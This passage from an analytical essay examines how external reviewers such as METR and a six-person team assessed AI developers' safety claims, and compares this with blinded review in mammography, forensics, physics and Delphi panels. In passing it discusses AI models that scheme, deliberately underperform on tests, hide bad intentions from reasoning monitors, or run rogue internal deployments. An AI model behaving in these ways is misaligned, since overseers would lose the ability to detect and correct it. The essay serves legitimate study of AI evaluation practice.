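When METR asked for more information, Anthropic also told it that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had repeated this mistake in its March review while criticising the survey, writing that all five changed their answers to negative ones. This is the clearest case in these reviews of an error passing from the developer to the reviewer. It probably wasn't anchoring, since METR seems to have had no other source for the count.

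### Agreement for different reasons

The May review is the most critical of METR's three reviews of Anthropic's reports from 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim, and that METR would probably have disagreed with the claim if the report had been its only evidence. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't do such research and, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that it could.

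METR also challenged Anthropic's reasoning that a model unable to fully automate AI research poses little risk of this kind. METR replied that a model might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, and that this could speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous. It also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields.

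METR's agreement with Anthropic shows that METR thought the conclusion was right by May, not that Anthropic was justified in reaching it in February. METR rejected Anthropic's argument and relied on its own evidence, which makes its review look independent, but that evidence included months of public use that Anthropic couldn't have had when it released the model. METR had also agreed in March that the sabotage risk from the same model was very low. Although that was a different risk, METR may have wanted its May review to be consistent with the opinion it had already published.

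METR's rating scale also hides how serious its objections were. METR rates an issue "critical" only if the issue makes it significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. Other issues are rated "significant" at most. Because METR accepted the conclusion based on outside evidence, it could not rate any flaw in Anthropic's argument critical, however serious the flaw. METR says it would have rated some issues critical without that evidence. A reader who sees no critical ratings might assume that Anthropic's argument was sound.

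### The pilot review of 2025

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the earlier report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR received a draft on 20 August 2025, and by late October it had agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier version of its list had 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final list had nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the final issues were new, so METR removed more than 11 of the earlier ones. METR didn't list the removed issues, so readers can't sort them as they can for Opus 4.6.

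The pilot produced the best example of a reviewer correcting a developer. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including several about the model's chain of thought. If training penalizes a model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes the reasoning less useful as evidence. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Close contact with the developer improved the evidence, because an outsider who could only send the model questions would have had little chance of discovering the problem.

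Other parts of the pilot made METR less independent. Some of its staff had informally commented on earlier drafts of the report, so METR was partly reviewing its own staff's work. METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own dataset of misbehaving AI agents, but decided against it after consulting Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic therefore helped METR decide not to collect this evidence, although the stated reason was sensible, since the behaviours in the dataset didn't closely match those the monitors were meant to detect.

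METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to see whether their accounts agreed with those answers. This is a small example of blinding. METR had interviewed only one such employee when it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

### METR's own framework

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) started from METR's own question instead of a developer's argument. METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared private information about how they used and monitored them. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for small rogue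 deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

During the same weeks, METR was reviewing Anthropic's claim that persistent rogue deployments inside the company added little to the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6. It agreed and raised no significant issue. This is compatible with METR's view that rogue deployments were already plausible, because a small deployment that staff can easily shut down may do little harm. But someone who read only the Opus 4.6 review would probably be surprised by that view.

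The choice of framework may explain part of this difference. But the companies gave METR their most capable internal models, which may have been stronger than Opus 4.6, and METR judged four companies instead of one. METR also knew the developers' views, since it had read their system cards and, in Anthropic's case, the risk report.

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact private information. Until they approved the release of their information, they could also withdraw without a public announcement. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that its need for good working relationships influenced the design of the exercise and some of its decisions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

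Five weeks after the Frontier Risk Report came out, a developer again had approval rights over a METR publication. On 26 June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and stated that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round of METR's own risk assessment for August to October 2026.

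### Six reviewers and a Google DeepMind safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, worked much less closely with the developer. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. It claimed that a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a basic understanding of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

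The six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months. Google clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. In between, the reviewers worked from published material.

The reviewers first studied a method for assessing safety cases called Assurance 2.0. Each then read Google's case alone, listed initial doubts and judged whether the case was complete. They divided up the work and discussed the case only after that. Together, these lists contained many of the concerns that the team later developed. At the end, the team returned to the lists and found several significant points that it had never followed up and might have forgotten without them. One was that Google treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when a model might have part of the ability.

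The reviewers made these first readings independently of one another, but all of them had read Google's conclusion. The team also mapped its own risk pathways after reading the case, though it now recommends that reviewers do this before seeing the developer's analysis. Some of these pathways do not require scheming. For example, staff might rely too heavily on an AI system and let other safeguards decay, or an unreliable model might cause severe harm by mistake.

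The reviewers' first concern was that Google's main claim was too vague to check. Google hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to write their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether Google had used the safety case to decide on the model's release or had written it only as research.

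The reviewers then disputed Google's argument that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be unusually stealthy to do so. They gave two counterexamples in which nobody had to hide anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

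The CrowdStrike example is strong, but the Knight Capital loss was well below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents. They disprove the general claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, but they don't show that someone could easily cause it on purpose. A company might be better at stopping an employee who repeatedly attempts sabotage than at preventing a single honest mistake. But a saboteur might need only one attempt, and Google had offered an analogy with human employees instead of the detailed evidence the reviewers wanted.

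The reviewers were milder about the test results. They judged that Google's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the tasks Google had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. Among other problems, Google hadn't ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

This review shows that outsiders can read a developer's conclusion and still object to much of the argument, but not that a distant reviewer is more accurate. The team set out to show that the system wasn't safe, to counter the developer's confirmation bias, and this could have led it to exaggerate flaws. It also judged Google by Assurance 2.0, a standard that Bloomfield, one of the team's members, had helped to develop. Many of the team's complaints concern missing information. METR had similar complaints about Anthropic,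 and several were resolved when Anthropic answered. If Google had replied to the reviewers' questions during those three months, they might have had fewer complaints too.

### How far did the reviewers contradict the developers?

The reviewers contradicted developers on facts, such as the missing survey answer and the pressure on the chain of thought. They also disputed the developers' reasoning. METR rejected the survey as a basis for calling a risk very low, and Barrett and colleagues rejected Google's theory of stealth. But none of these reviewers concluded that a model was dangerous after its developer had called it safe. The reviewers of Google's case came closest by finding gaps in the argument, but they didn't claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme successfully.

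A long list of objections therefore can't prove that a reviewer escaped the developer's influence. The German defence lawyers described earlier opposed the prosecution, yet they still recommended longer sentences when the prosecutor had demanded longer ones. Similarly, METR could find dozens of faults in a report and still reach a conclusion closer to "very low" than it would have without reading the report.

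The table compares the conditions under which the reviewers worked.

| Review | Starting framework | Developer's control over publication | Overall conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Anthropic's nine pathways | Check for confidential information | Agreed that risk was very low |
| METR, March 2026, Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's eight pathways | Redactions and a general veto | Agreed, with significant objections |
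| METR, May 2026, automated research | Anthropic's argument, partly challenged | Redactions and a general veto | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| METR, May 2026, four companies | METR's own | Redactions and silent withdrawal, but no approval | Small rogue deployments were plausible |
| Barrett and colleagues, April 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's case, then the reviewers' own pathways | Chance to comment on a draft | Important gaps in the safety case |

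### Other explanations for METR's agreement

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews in the table. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic was right each time. In the earlier example, a blind evaluator passed 90% of safe models and an anchored one passed 95%. At those rates, if Anthropic was right all three times, a blind evaluator would agree every time with a probability of about 73%, and an anchored one about 86%. Three agreements therefore favour anchoring by only about 1.2 to 1, and it would take 43 in a row to favour it by 10 to 1. The rates are only illustrative, and two of METR's reviews concern the same model, but three agreements are clearly far too few to reveal anchoring.

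METR may also have agreed because it saw good evidence that wasn't public. For example, during the automated research review, Anthropic privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and details of how its staff used it. METR said this was meaningful additional evidence that the risk was lower. Giving weight to such evidence isn't anchoring, but Anthropic chose much of what METR saw, and readers can't check whether METR gave it the right weight.

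METR could often agree with developers even if its judgement were independent, because developers are more likely to invite a review when they expect to pass, and to choose an evaluator they trust. Someone other than the company's managers could decide whether to invite a review and from whom. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, could request an external review of the August 2026 report but hadn't done so when he wrote.

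Contract terms are another possible explanation, since a reviewer who fears a veto might soften their conclusions. The May review is some evidence against this, because METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that it was conducting the reviews, so a veto would probably have become known. The Frontier Risk Report was weaker in this respect, because although no company could veto it, a company that disliked its results could have left without the public learning that it had taken part.

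None of these reviews has a comparison group that did not see the developer's conclusion, so they can't show whether, or how much, that conclusion influenced the reviewers. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments, reviews and model evaluations up to September 2026, and marks three as having no company involvement. All three evaluate Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen. They can't serve as a comparison because METR never reviewed those developers' safety claims in partnership with them.

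## How do other fields keep a second reviewer blind, and does it work?

Nobody knows what METR would have concluded about Claude Opus 4.6 without reading Anthropic's verdict, because nobody did a blind assessment. Radiologists, forensic examiners and physicists sometimes use blinded parallel review, in which a second person assesses a case without knowing the first person's result, and someone then compares the two. The hidden information differs between fields. For example, a radiologist's software can hide a colleague's conclusion, while a physicist's can hide the answer to the physicist's own calculation.

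### Two readers for every mammogram

In England's breast screening programme, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. The second reader can see the first reader's decision at some centres, while at others the software hides it and shows only the word "Entered". *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compares the two arrangements using data on 1,119,191 women screened at 43 centres.

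When the first reader recommended a recall, second readers disagreed in 33.0% of cases if they could see the recommendation and in 38.6% if they couldn't. If blinding caused the whole difference, seeing the recommendation removed about one disagreement in seven. When the first reader gave an all-clear, seeing it made no detectable difference. Among women cleared by the first reader at their first screening, second readers recalled about 2.3% whether or not they were blinded.

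English readers therefore seem to copy a first reader's alarm but not reassurance. This is encouraging, since a reassuring verdict is the bigger worry in AI evaluation. A programme in the south of the Netherlands, which alternated monthly between blinded and non-blinded reading, had less encouraging results. Cooper and colleagues report that it recalled more women and caught a larger share of the cancers when the second reader was blinded.

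| | England, decision visible | England, blinded | Netherlands, decision visible | Netherlands, blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 4.16% | 3.96% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Share of cancers caught | 82.6% | 82.4% | 75.5% | 83.1% |

The last row counts a cancer as missed if it appeared in the two or three years after an all-clear. The Dutch difference in that row is statistically significant, but neither country's difference in cancers found is.

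The Dutch comparison is more trustworthy because a single programme used both methods. In England, each centre mostly used one method, and centres differ in other ways. English first readers also recalled slightly fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%). First readers decide before second readers, so copying can't explain that difference, and some of the gap in recalls probably reflects differences between centres.

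The two countries' results may differ because they handled disagreement differently. In England, it led to a third opinion. In the Dutch programme, a woman went straight to hospital for tests if either reader wanted to recall her, so a second reader who contradicted an all-clear was solely responsible for sending her there. Dutch readers who could see the all-clear may have been reluctant to do this. Disagreements accounted for 57% of recalls when the second reader was blinded and 29% when she wasn't. So a reviewer's willingness to challenge a reassuring verdict may depend on the consequences of challenging it.

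### Settling the disagreements

Blinding produces more disagreements, which English centres settle through arbitration. At most centres a group of readers decides, and at the rest a single third reader does. Copying undermines arbitration, because a second reader who goes along with a mistaken recall leaves no disagreement to settle.

Without arbitration, a blinded second reader finds more cancers but also raises many false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch screenings. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. That is about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first readers. Some of the extra cancers were small and slow-growing, and might never have caused harm.

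A screening cost €66 in total, and less than a tenth of that paid for the radiologists' reading. The bigger drawback of blinding was that some women had unnecessary tests. The earlier Dutch comparison also found more biopsies with benign results under blinded reading.

Arbitration reduces the false alarms, but arbitrators can also dismiss real cancers. Researchers later had a third radiologist settle the disagreements from the Dutch comparison as an exercise. According to Cooper and colleagues, arbitration would have cut recalls under blinded reading from 3.3% to 2.2%, but also the share of cancers caught from 83% to 76%, which is about what non-blinded readers had caught without arbitration. The third radiologist wasn't deciding about real patients and may have been less cautious as a result. But the exercise shows that an organisation can lose the benefit of an independent second opinion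 when it settles the disagreement.

Arbitrators often aren't blind either. In Denmark, where both readers work blind, the arbitrator sees both decisions, according to *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*.

Blinding in screening removes the influence of one colleague's conclusion. Both readers still examine the same images and choose from the same list of decisions, so they can make the same mistake if an image is misleading. Coolen and colleagues note that the Dutch radiologists could also see the opinion of the mammographer who took the images, who records whether she would recall the woman.

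In Scotland's breast screening programme, the second reader starts blind but can choose to look at the first reader's opinion. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, analysed 83,265 Scottish examinations by 11 readers. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were, and less often with less experienced ones.

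Pairs who agreed more often didn't find measurably fewer cancers. Deferring to an experienced reader may be sensible, and de Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could learn from seeing the first opinion. But the data didn't show which second readers had looked at the first opinion, and the study left out cancers diagnosed between screenings, which would best reveal shared mistakes.

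### Blind verification in crime laboratories

A mammogram gets a second reading whatever the first reader decides, but a crime laboratory may ask for a second examination only when the first examiner declares a match, as the FBI did in the Mayfield case. In non-blind verification, the second examiner also knows the first examiner's decision.

Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that laboratories should abandon this practice because it tends to reinforce errors while appearing to corroborate them. They also say blind verification urgently needs more research to show how well it works.

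Second reviewers who know the first reviewer's conclusion appear to rarely disagree with it. Firearms examiners compare bullets and cartridge cases to determine whether the same gun fired them. Scientific American reports that a prominent examiner testified in 2023 that, in more than 50 years, he had never seen a second examiner disagree with the first.

Careful work would naturally produce that result only if examiners were almost perfect, and a test from the same year suggests they aren't. Scurich and Albright describe how about 280 examiners compared a bullet from a known gun with four others, none of them fired from that gun. Three of the four came from a single other gun, and examiners wrongly matched these to the known gun 19.2% of the time. This test was exceptional, since error rates on the same company's firearms tests are usually 1% or less, but the company designs its tests to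 be fairly easy.

If a blind verifier had checked each of those wrong matches and made errors independently at the same rate, she would have repeated about one in five. She would have called many of the others "inconclusive" rather than firmly correcting them, because nearly half of all answers on these bullets were "inconclusive". Examiners' errors probably aren't independent, though, since an examiner is more likely to misjudge a bullet that another examiner misjudged. So blind verification would catch some wrong matches, raise doubts about others and miss the rest.

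A 2020 article in *Science & Justice* found bias in non-blind peer review of bullet and cartridge comparisons, according to a summary by Forensic Resources, a website on forensic evidence. Higher-status examiners strongly influenced the outcome of discussions, much as experienced readers seem to influence their juniors in Scottish screening.

A verifier may be able to guess the first result even if nobody tells her. If a laboratory sends out only matches for verification, she knows that the first examiner found a match. That is why the US Inspector General recommended adding non-matching pairs of prints as decoys. With equal numbers of matches and non-matches, she could not infer the first result from receiving a case, but the laboratory would have to do twice as many verifications.

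The Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas hides mock samples in its ordinary casework. According to Undark (2026), its examiners can't tell whether a case is real or a test. The laboratory knows the correct answers to the mock samples, so it can measure how often examiners are wrong, whereas comparing two examiners shows only how often they disagree. The hidden tests can show how reliable a second opinion from that laboratory is likely to be, although they don't provide a second opinion on real cases.

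Blind verification removes only the influence of the first examiner's conclusion. The verifier still compares the crime-scene mark with the suspect's print, and seeing the print can change how she reads the mark, as it did in the Mayfield case.

### Revealing evidence in stages

Linear sequential unmasking addresses that problem by controlling the order in which an examiner sees the evidence. In a fingerprint case, it works like this:

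1. The examiner studies the crime-scene mark alone and records its distinctive features.
2. She records her judgement so far, such as whether the mark is clear enough to compare, and her confidence in it.
3. She sees the suspect's print and compares it with the mark.
4. If the comparison changes her view of the mark, she may revise her earlier analysis, but only within set limits. She logs every change.

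The limits in the last step matter because seeing a suspect's print can help an examiner notice a real feature she had overlooked, or lead her to imagine one. A ban on changes would exclude the real features along with the imaginary ones. A log allows both, but lets a later reader see which features the examiner added only after seeing the suspect's print. Such a log would have shown the five false features in the Mayfield case as late additions.

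*Linear sequential unmasking–expanded*, or LSU-E, extends the idea from comparisons to other kinds of decision. According to *Biased and Biasing*, people should start with the evidence rather than a suspect or theory, and then see the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information before the rest. For example, a detective would watch camera footage before reading witness statements. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* adds that LSU-E is also meant to reduce noise, which is random variation between judgements that should be the same.

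These criteria can conflict. The suspect's print is essential to a comparison but also highly biasing, so the examiner sees it only after analysing the mark. Someone has to decide when to reveal each piece of information for every type of case, and the examiner can't easily do this herself without seeing the information she is meant to wait for.

Before deciding the order in which an examiner sees information, a laboratory must decide which information she should see at all. She should see only what is task-relevant, meaning what she needs to answer her own question with her own expertise. The type of surface a fingerprint came from is task-relevant because it helps explain distortions in the mark. A suspect's confession is not, because although it may be excellent evidence of guilt, it doesn't help her compare ridge patterns. If the confession influences her, a jury that hears about both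 the confession and the match will count the confession twice.

Task-irrelevant information still influences experts. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes research in which handwriting experts who knew that a suspect had confessed were more likely to attribute a signature to that suspect. According to Scurich and Albright, a professional committee spoke to firearms examiners who had made wrong matches in the 2023 test and found that some had let irrelevant information or their own expectations affect their conclusions.

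Relevant information can also mislead if it is unreliable. *Operation makalu air crash* describes the identification of two bodies after a crash. One victim's family remembered that he had lost an upper right back tooth, which initially suggested that he was the first body. The investigators then found that the second body lacked an upper left molar. Without the dentist's records, they couldn't rule out that the distressed family had confused left and right, so they disregarded the family's account. They would not have made the initial guess if they had examined both sets of teeth before hearing the account.

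According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory began to emphasise a more linear approach at least partly because of the Mayfield investigation. We can see from that case why the order of evidence could matter, but not how many errors the new order prevents. To measure that, researchers could give examiners marks of known origin, show half the examiners the suspect's print before they analyse the mark and the other half afterwards, and compare the two groups' errors. They would need to count missed matches as well as false ones, since an examiner who commits to a poor early analysis might stick to it and miss a true match.

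Sequential unmasking keeps the suspect's print and other context from influencing the examiner's first recorded judgement. It can't do the same for the final judgement, because by then she has seen everything relevant. But a reader who has the log can compare the two judgements, and the examiner still gets all the information she needs eventually. Somebody else has chosen the question, the material and the order, so she works within their framing throughout.

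### Hiding the answer from physicists

Physicists use blinding to keep their expectations from biasing an analysis. They have to make many small decisions, such as which data to discard, and several options may be equally defensible. If they can see how each option changes the result, they may unintentionally favour the ones that bring it closer to the value they expect.

They may also stop checking too soon. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* explains that an experimenter whose result disagrees with theory will look for a bug, probably find one, and keep fixing bugs until the agreement is acceptable. Any remaining bugs that push the result towards the expected value stay in. Similarly, an AI evaluator could stop improving her elicitation once a model's score roughly matched the developer's.

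The psychologist MacCoun and the physicist Perlmutter (2015) argued in *Nature* that more sciences should adopt blind analysis, in which scientists modify the data so that they can't know their results until they have mostly finished the analysis (Stanford News, 2015). Usually someone other than the analyst alters the data, although a computer program can do this instead.

The KTeV experiment provides a good example. Its physicists measured a quantity called ε′/ε, which describes a tiny difference in the behaviour of matter and antimatter. They expected a value somewhere between one and ten ten-thousandths. As Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, explains, their software displayed a disguised number instead:

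displayed value = (+1 or −1) × actual result + C.

The software randomly chose both the sign and the constant C, and kept them secret. Suppose that the actual result was 20 ten-thousandths, the sign was −1 and C was 50. The physicists would see 30. If they then corrected a fault in the analysis and the actual result rose to 22, the displayed value would fall to 28. They could see that the correction mattered, and by how much, but not whether it had moved the result towards the value they expected. (The numbers are invented, but the method is KTeV's.)

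The team could settle every part of the analysis this way, including the uncertainty estimate. It revealed the actual result only a week before announcing it. According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), an analysis is fully blind only if researchers accept the revealed result without changing any step.

Hiding a number isn't enough if something else reveals it. Physicists on the BABAR experiment studied whether certain particles and their antiparticles decay differently. A graph of the two sets of decays would have shown roughly how large the difference was, so they reversed one set and shifted both by a secret amount. They also stopped drawing the fitted curve over the data, because its shape would have revealed the answer. *The Physics of the B Factories* (2014) warns analysts to check whether other figures or tables could reveal a hidden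 result.

BABAR also used blinding in its internal reviews. Reviewers examined each analysis and asked for changes while the result was still hidden, and the team revealed the result only once the reviewers were satisfied. Liking the result therefore couldn't lead reviewers to excuse a weak method.

Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) similarly gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The teams criticised one another's methods before seeing one another's results. Their answers ranged from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a strong bias against dark-skinned players, and 20 of the 29 teams found a statistically significant link. Two blind reviewers may therefore disagree without either having made an obvious mistake, because reasonable methods can give different answers.

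### How much does blind analysis help?

Physicists disagree about how much bias there is to prevent. Roodman points to a set of measurements of the relative lifetimes of particles called B mesons, which agree so closely that chance would produce such agreement only about 1.5% of the time. This suggests that some teams adjusted their work until it fitted earlier results, but it can't show which teams did so, and Roodman doesn't accuse any of them individually.

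*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) is more sceptical. It looks at historical measurements that clustered around one value for years and then moved abruptly to another. The shifts coincided with large improvements in accuracy, which suggests that physicists had adopted new measurement techniques. The older measurements may therefore have agreed because they shared a flawed technique, which blinding wouldn't have fixed.

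Sceptics also object that blinding can seriously hinder the search for errors and can prevent physicists from studying unexpected events in the hidden data. *A precision measurement of the muon decay parameter delta* (2011) argues that hiding a result's value doesn't impede the work, because the value contains no information about whether the result is correct.

Each side is right about a different kind of blinding. A secret offset hides one number and leaves the data open to inspection, so it has few drawbacks, although a physicist might miss an error that would have produced an obviously absurd answer without the offset. Other experiments hide the data themselves. Physicists looking for a rare decay, for instance, may keep all the events that could be signs of it in a closed "box" until they have finalized their method. If a faulty detector produces strange events inside the box, nobody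 will see them until it is opened, when it is too late to change the analysis without breaking the blind.

Roodman accepts that some work is hard to blind. A physicist searching for a new particle may not know where in the data it would appear, so it is unclear which data to hide. Yet Roodman thinks such searches may be the most vulnerable to bias. Physicists can develop their method on a small part of the data and then apply it unchanged to the full set, but they may miss problems if the part is too small, and the blinding achieves little if it is too large. AI evaluators face a similar difficulty when they look for dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

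MacCoun and Perlmutter recognise two obstacles to wider use of blinding. Researchers have to hide the result while preserving the features of the data needed for a proper analysis, and they need an incentive to adopt a method that may deprive them of the finding they want. MacCoun and Perlmutter also say future research should test how well different forms of blinding work instead of assuming they do.

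Blind analysis removes the influence of the result but not of the framing, since physicists still choose what to measure, which theory to use and which possible errors to investigate. A team that misunderstands its detector will get a wrong answer even if it follows the blinding procedure faithfully.

### The blind auditing game

Marks and colleagues (2025) brought blinding to the study of AI models with a "blind auditing game", in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. Like the Houston laboratory's mock samples, the exercise had a known answer, so the organisers could check the teams' conclusions. Evaluators of real models seldom have a known answer to check against.

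The teams in this design were not given a developer's statement that the model was safe, so they had no reassuring conclusion to anchor on. But they knew to look for a hidden objective, which gave them a reason to keep going after a promising lead failed. An evaluator who has just read a reassuring risk report has less reason to persist, and the model she is testing might have an entirely different kind of problem. A team's success in such a game is therefore better evidence that its methods can uncover a hidden objective than that the team would have looked for one without being told to.

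A game in which every model hides something also can't measure false alarms. To measure them, the organisers would have to include some ordinary models without telling the teams which ones they were.

### When reviewers know too little

Blinding can also remove information that a reviewer needs to judge what she sees. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. They could see the first reader's marks on the images, and in a randomly chosen half of the cases they were told whether those marks came from another radiologist or an AI system.

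The second readers corrected an error by the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source of the first reading, and in 13.6% when they didn't. They had learned beforehand how accurate the AI was and how it typically failed, but they could use this knowledge only if they knew which marks were the AI's. They were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first reading if it came from the AI.

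The sample was small, and 85 of the 220 women had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening, so the size of the effect may be different in clinics. The experiment also gives no evidence against hiding the first reader's conclusion, since every second reader could see it. They saw the conclusion without its source, which may be particularly bad because the first reader could influence them while they lacked the information to judge how far to trust the conclusion.

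## What does the private first round of the Delphi method protect?

Members of a Delphi panel learn one another's conclusions only after each has privately recorded her own, whereas a blinded second reader may never learn the first reader's conclusion. The Delphi method is meant to combine independent judgement with the benefit of hearing what other experts think.

RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, say its purpose was to obtain the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to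 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360. The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2, but nobody could check whether the answers had become more accurate.

### What each step does

A typical Delphi exercise has four steps:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and anonymously.
2. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles (which mark off the middle half).
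3. The experts may revise their answers, and those far from the median may have to give reasons, which the organiser passes on.
4. After a few rounds, the organiser reports the median of the final answers and how widely they still differ.

These steps are meant to avoid the usual problems of committees. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, cites evidence that whoever talks most tends to sway a group, and that influence over the group doesn't correlate significantly with competence. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to such people. Controlled feedback cuts out irrelevant and repetitive talk. The statistical summary removes the need for a unanimous answer, so the group can finish without dissenters giving in. Dalkey and Helmer, quoted on the website Sustainability Methods, also worried that open argument encourages "a tendency to defend a stand once taken". Because the answers are anonymous, experts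 can abandon theirs without embarrassment.

The answers are anonymous in every round, but they are independent only in the first. After that, the experts have seen a summary of the panel's answers, and they draw on the panel's evidence as well as their own. The first round is therefore the only record of what each expert thought, and how much they disagreed, before they influenced one another.

### Closer agreement on the same wrong answer

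Suppose five experts estimate how many percentage points a model adds to an amateur's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory protocol, and the true answer is 12. After the first round they learn that their median estimate is 6, and each moves their own estimate halfway towards it.

| | Estimates | Highest minus lowest | Median | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 2, 4, 6, 9, 15 | 13 | 6 | 6 |
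| Round two | 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 10.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 6 |

The experts now differ by half as much, but the median is as wrong as before. The mean has become slightly worse, falling from 7.2 to 6.6. Someone who saw only the second round might also rule out the true answer, because no expert's estimate is now above 10.5. But the experts' average individual error has fallen from 6 points to 5.4. The Estimize forecasters showed the same pattern when they could see one another's forecasts.

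*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) points out that the median can't change unless some people cross it. If the expert who said 6 found a good reason to say 9, and nobody else moved, the median would rise to 9 and its error would fall to 3. Simply moving closer to the median wouldn't change it.

The mean can improve more easily. If the experts who said 9 and 15 keep their answers while the other three move halfway to the median, the mean rises from 7.2 to 7.8. In Dalkey's experiments, too, people who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. Feedback can therefore help if it mostly moves the people who are most wrong.

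But some versions of the method put more pressure on outliers, whether or not they are right. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version that invites experts whose answers fall outside the middle half of responses to defend or reconsider them. In the example, the expert who said 15 would be asked to explain her answer, while the one who said 6 would not, although 15 is closer to the truth.

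### Do the later rounds improve the answer?

RAND tested the method by asking students questions with known answers, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. In the 220 comparisons that Dalkey (1969) reports, the median became more accurate after feedback in 89, less accurate in 51 and stayed the same in 80. This is a modest improvement, and more rounds don't necessarily add to it. In one experiment, the second-round answers were more accurate than the fourth-round ones.

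The students' agreement grew faster than their accuracy. In the first round, the median tended to be further from the truth on questions where the students disagreed more, so disagreement was a useful warning of error, though a weak one for any single question (the correlation was only 0.26). After feedback, the same amount of disagreement went with a larger error than before. Dalkey concluded that the students had converged too much. A reader who knows only the final spread is therefore likely to be overconfident, and needs the first-round answers to see how much of the agreement came from feedback.

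The feedback may not account for all of the improvement. Dalkey describes an earlier study by Brown and Helmer in which 23 people answered 20 questions, saw a summary and answered again. Another 11 people answered the same questions twice without feedback or a reminder of their first answers. Their second answers were as accurate as those of the people who had seen the summary. Perhaps people improve partly because they think about a question twice, which an evaluator could do without hearing anyone else's view.

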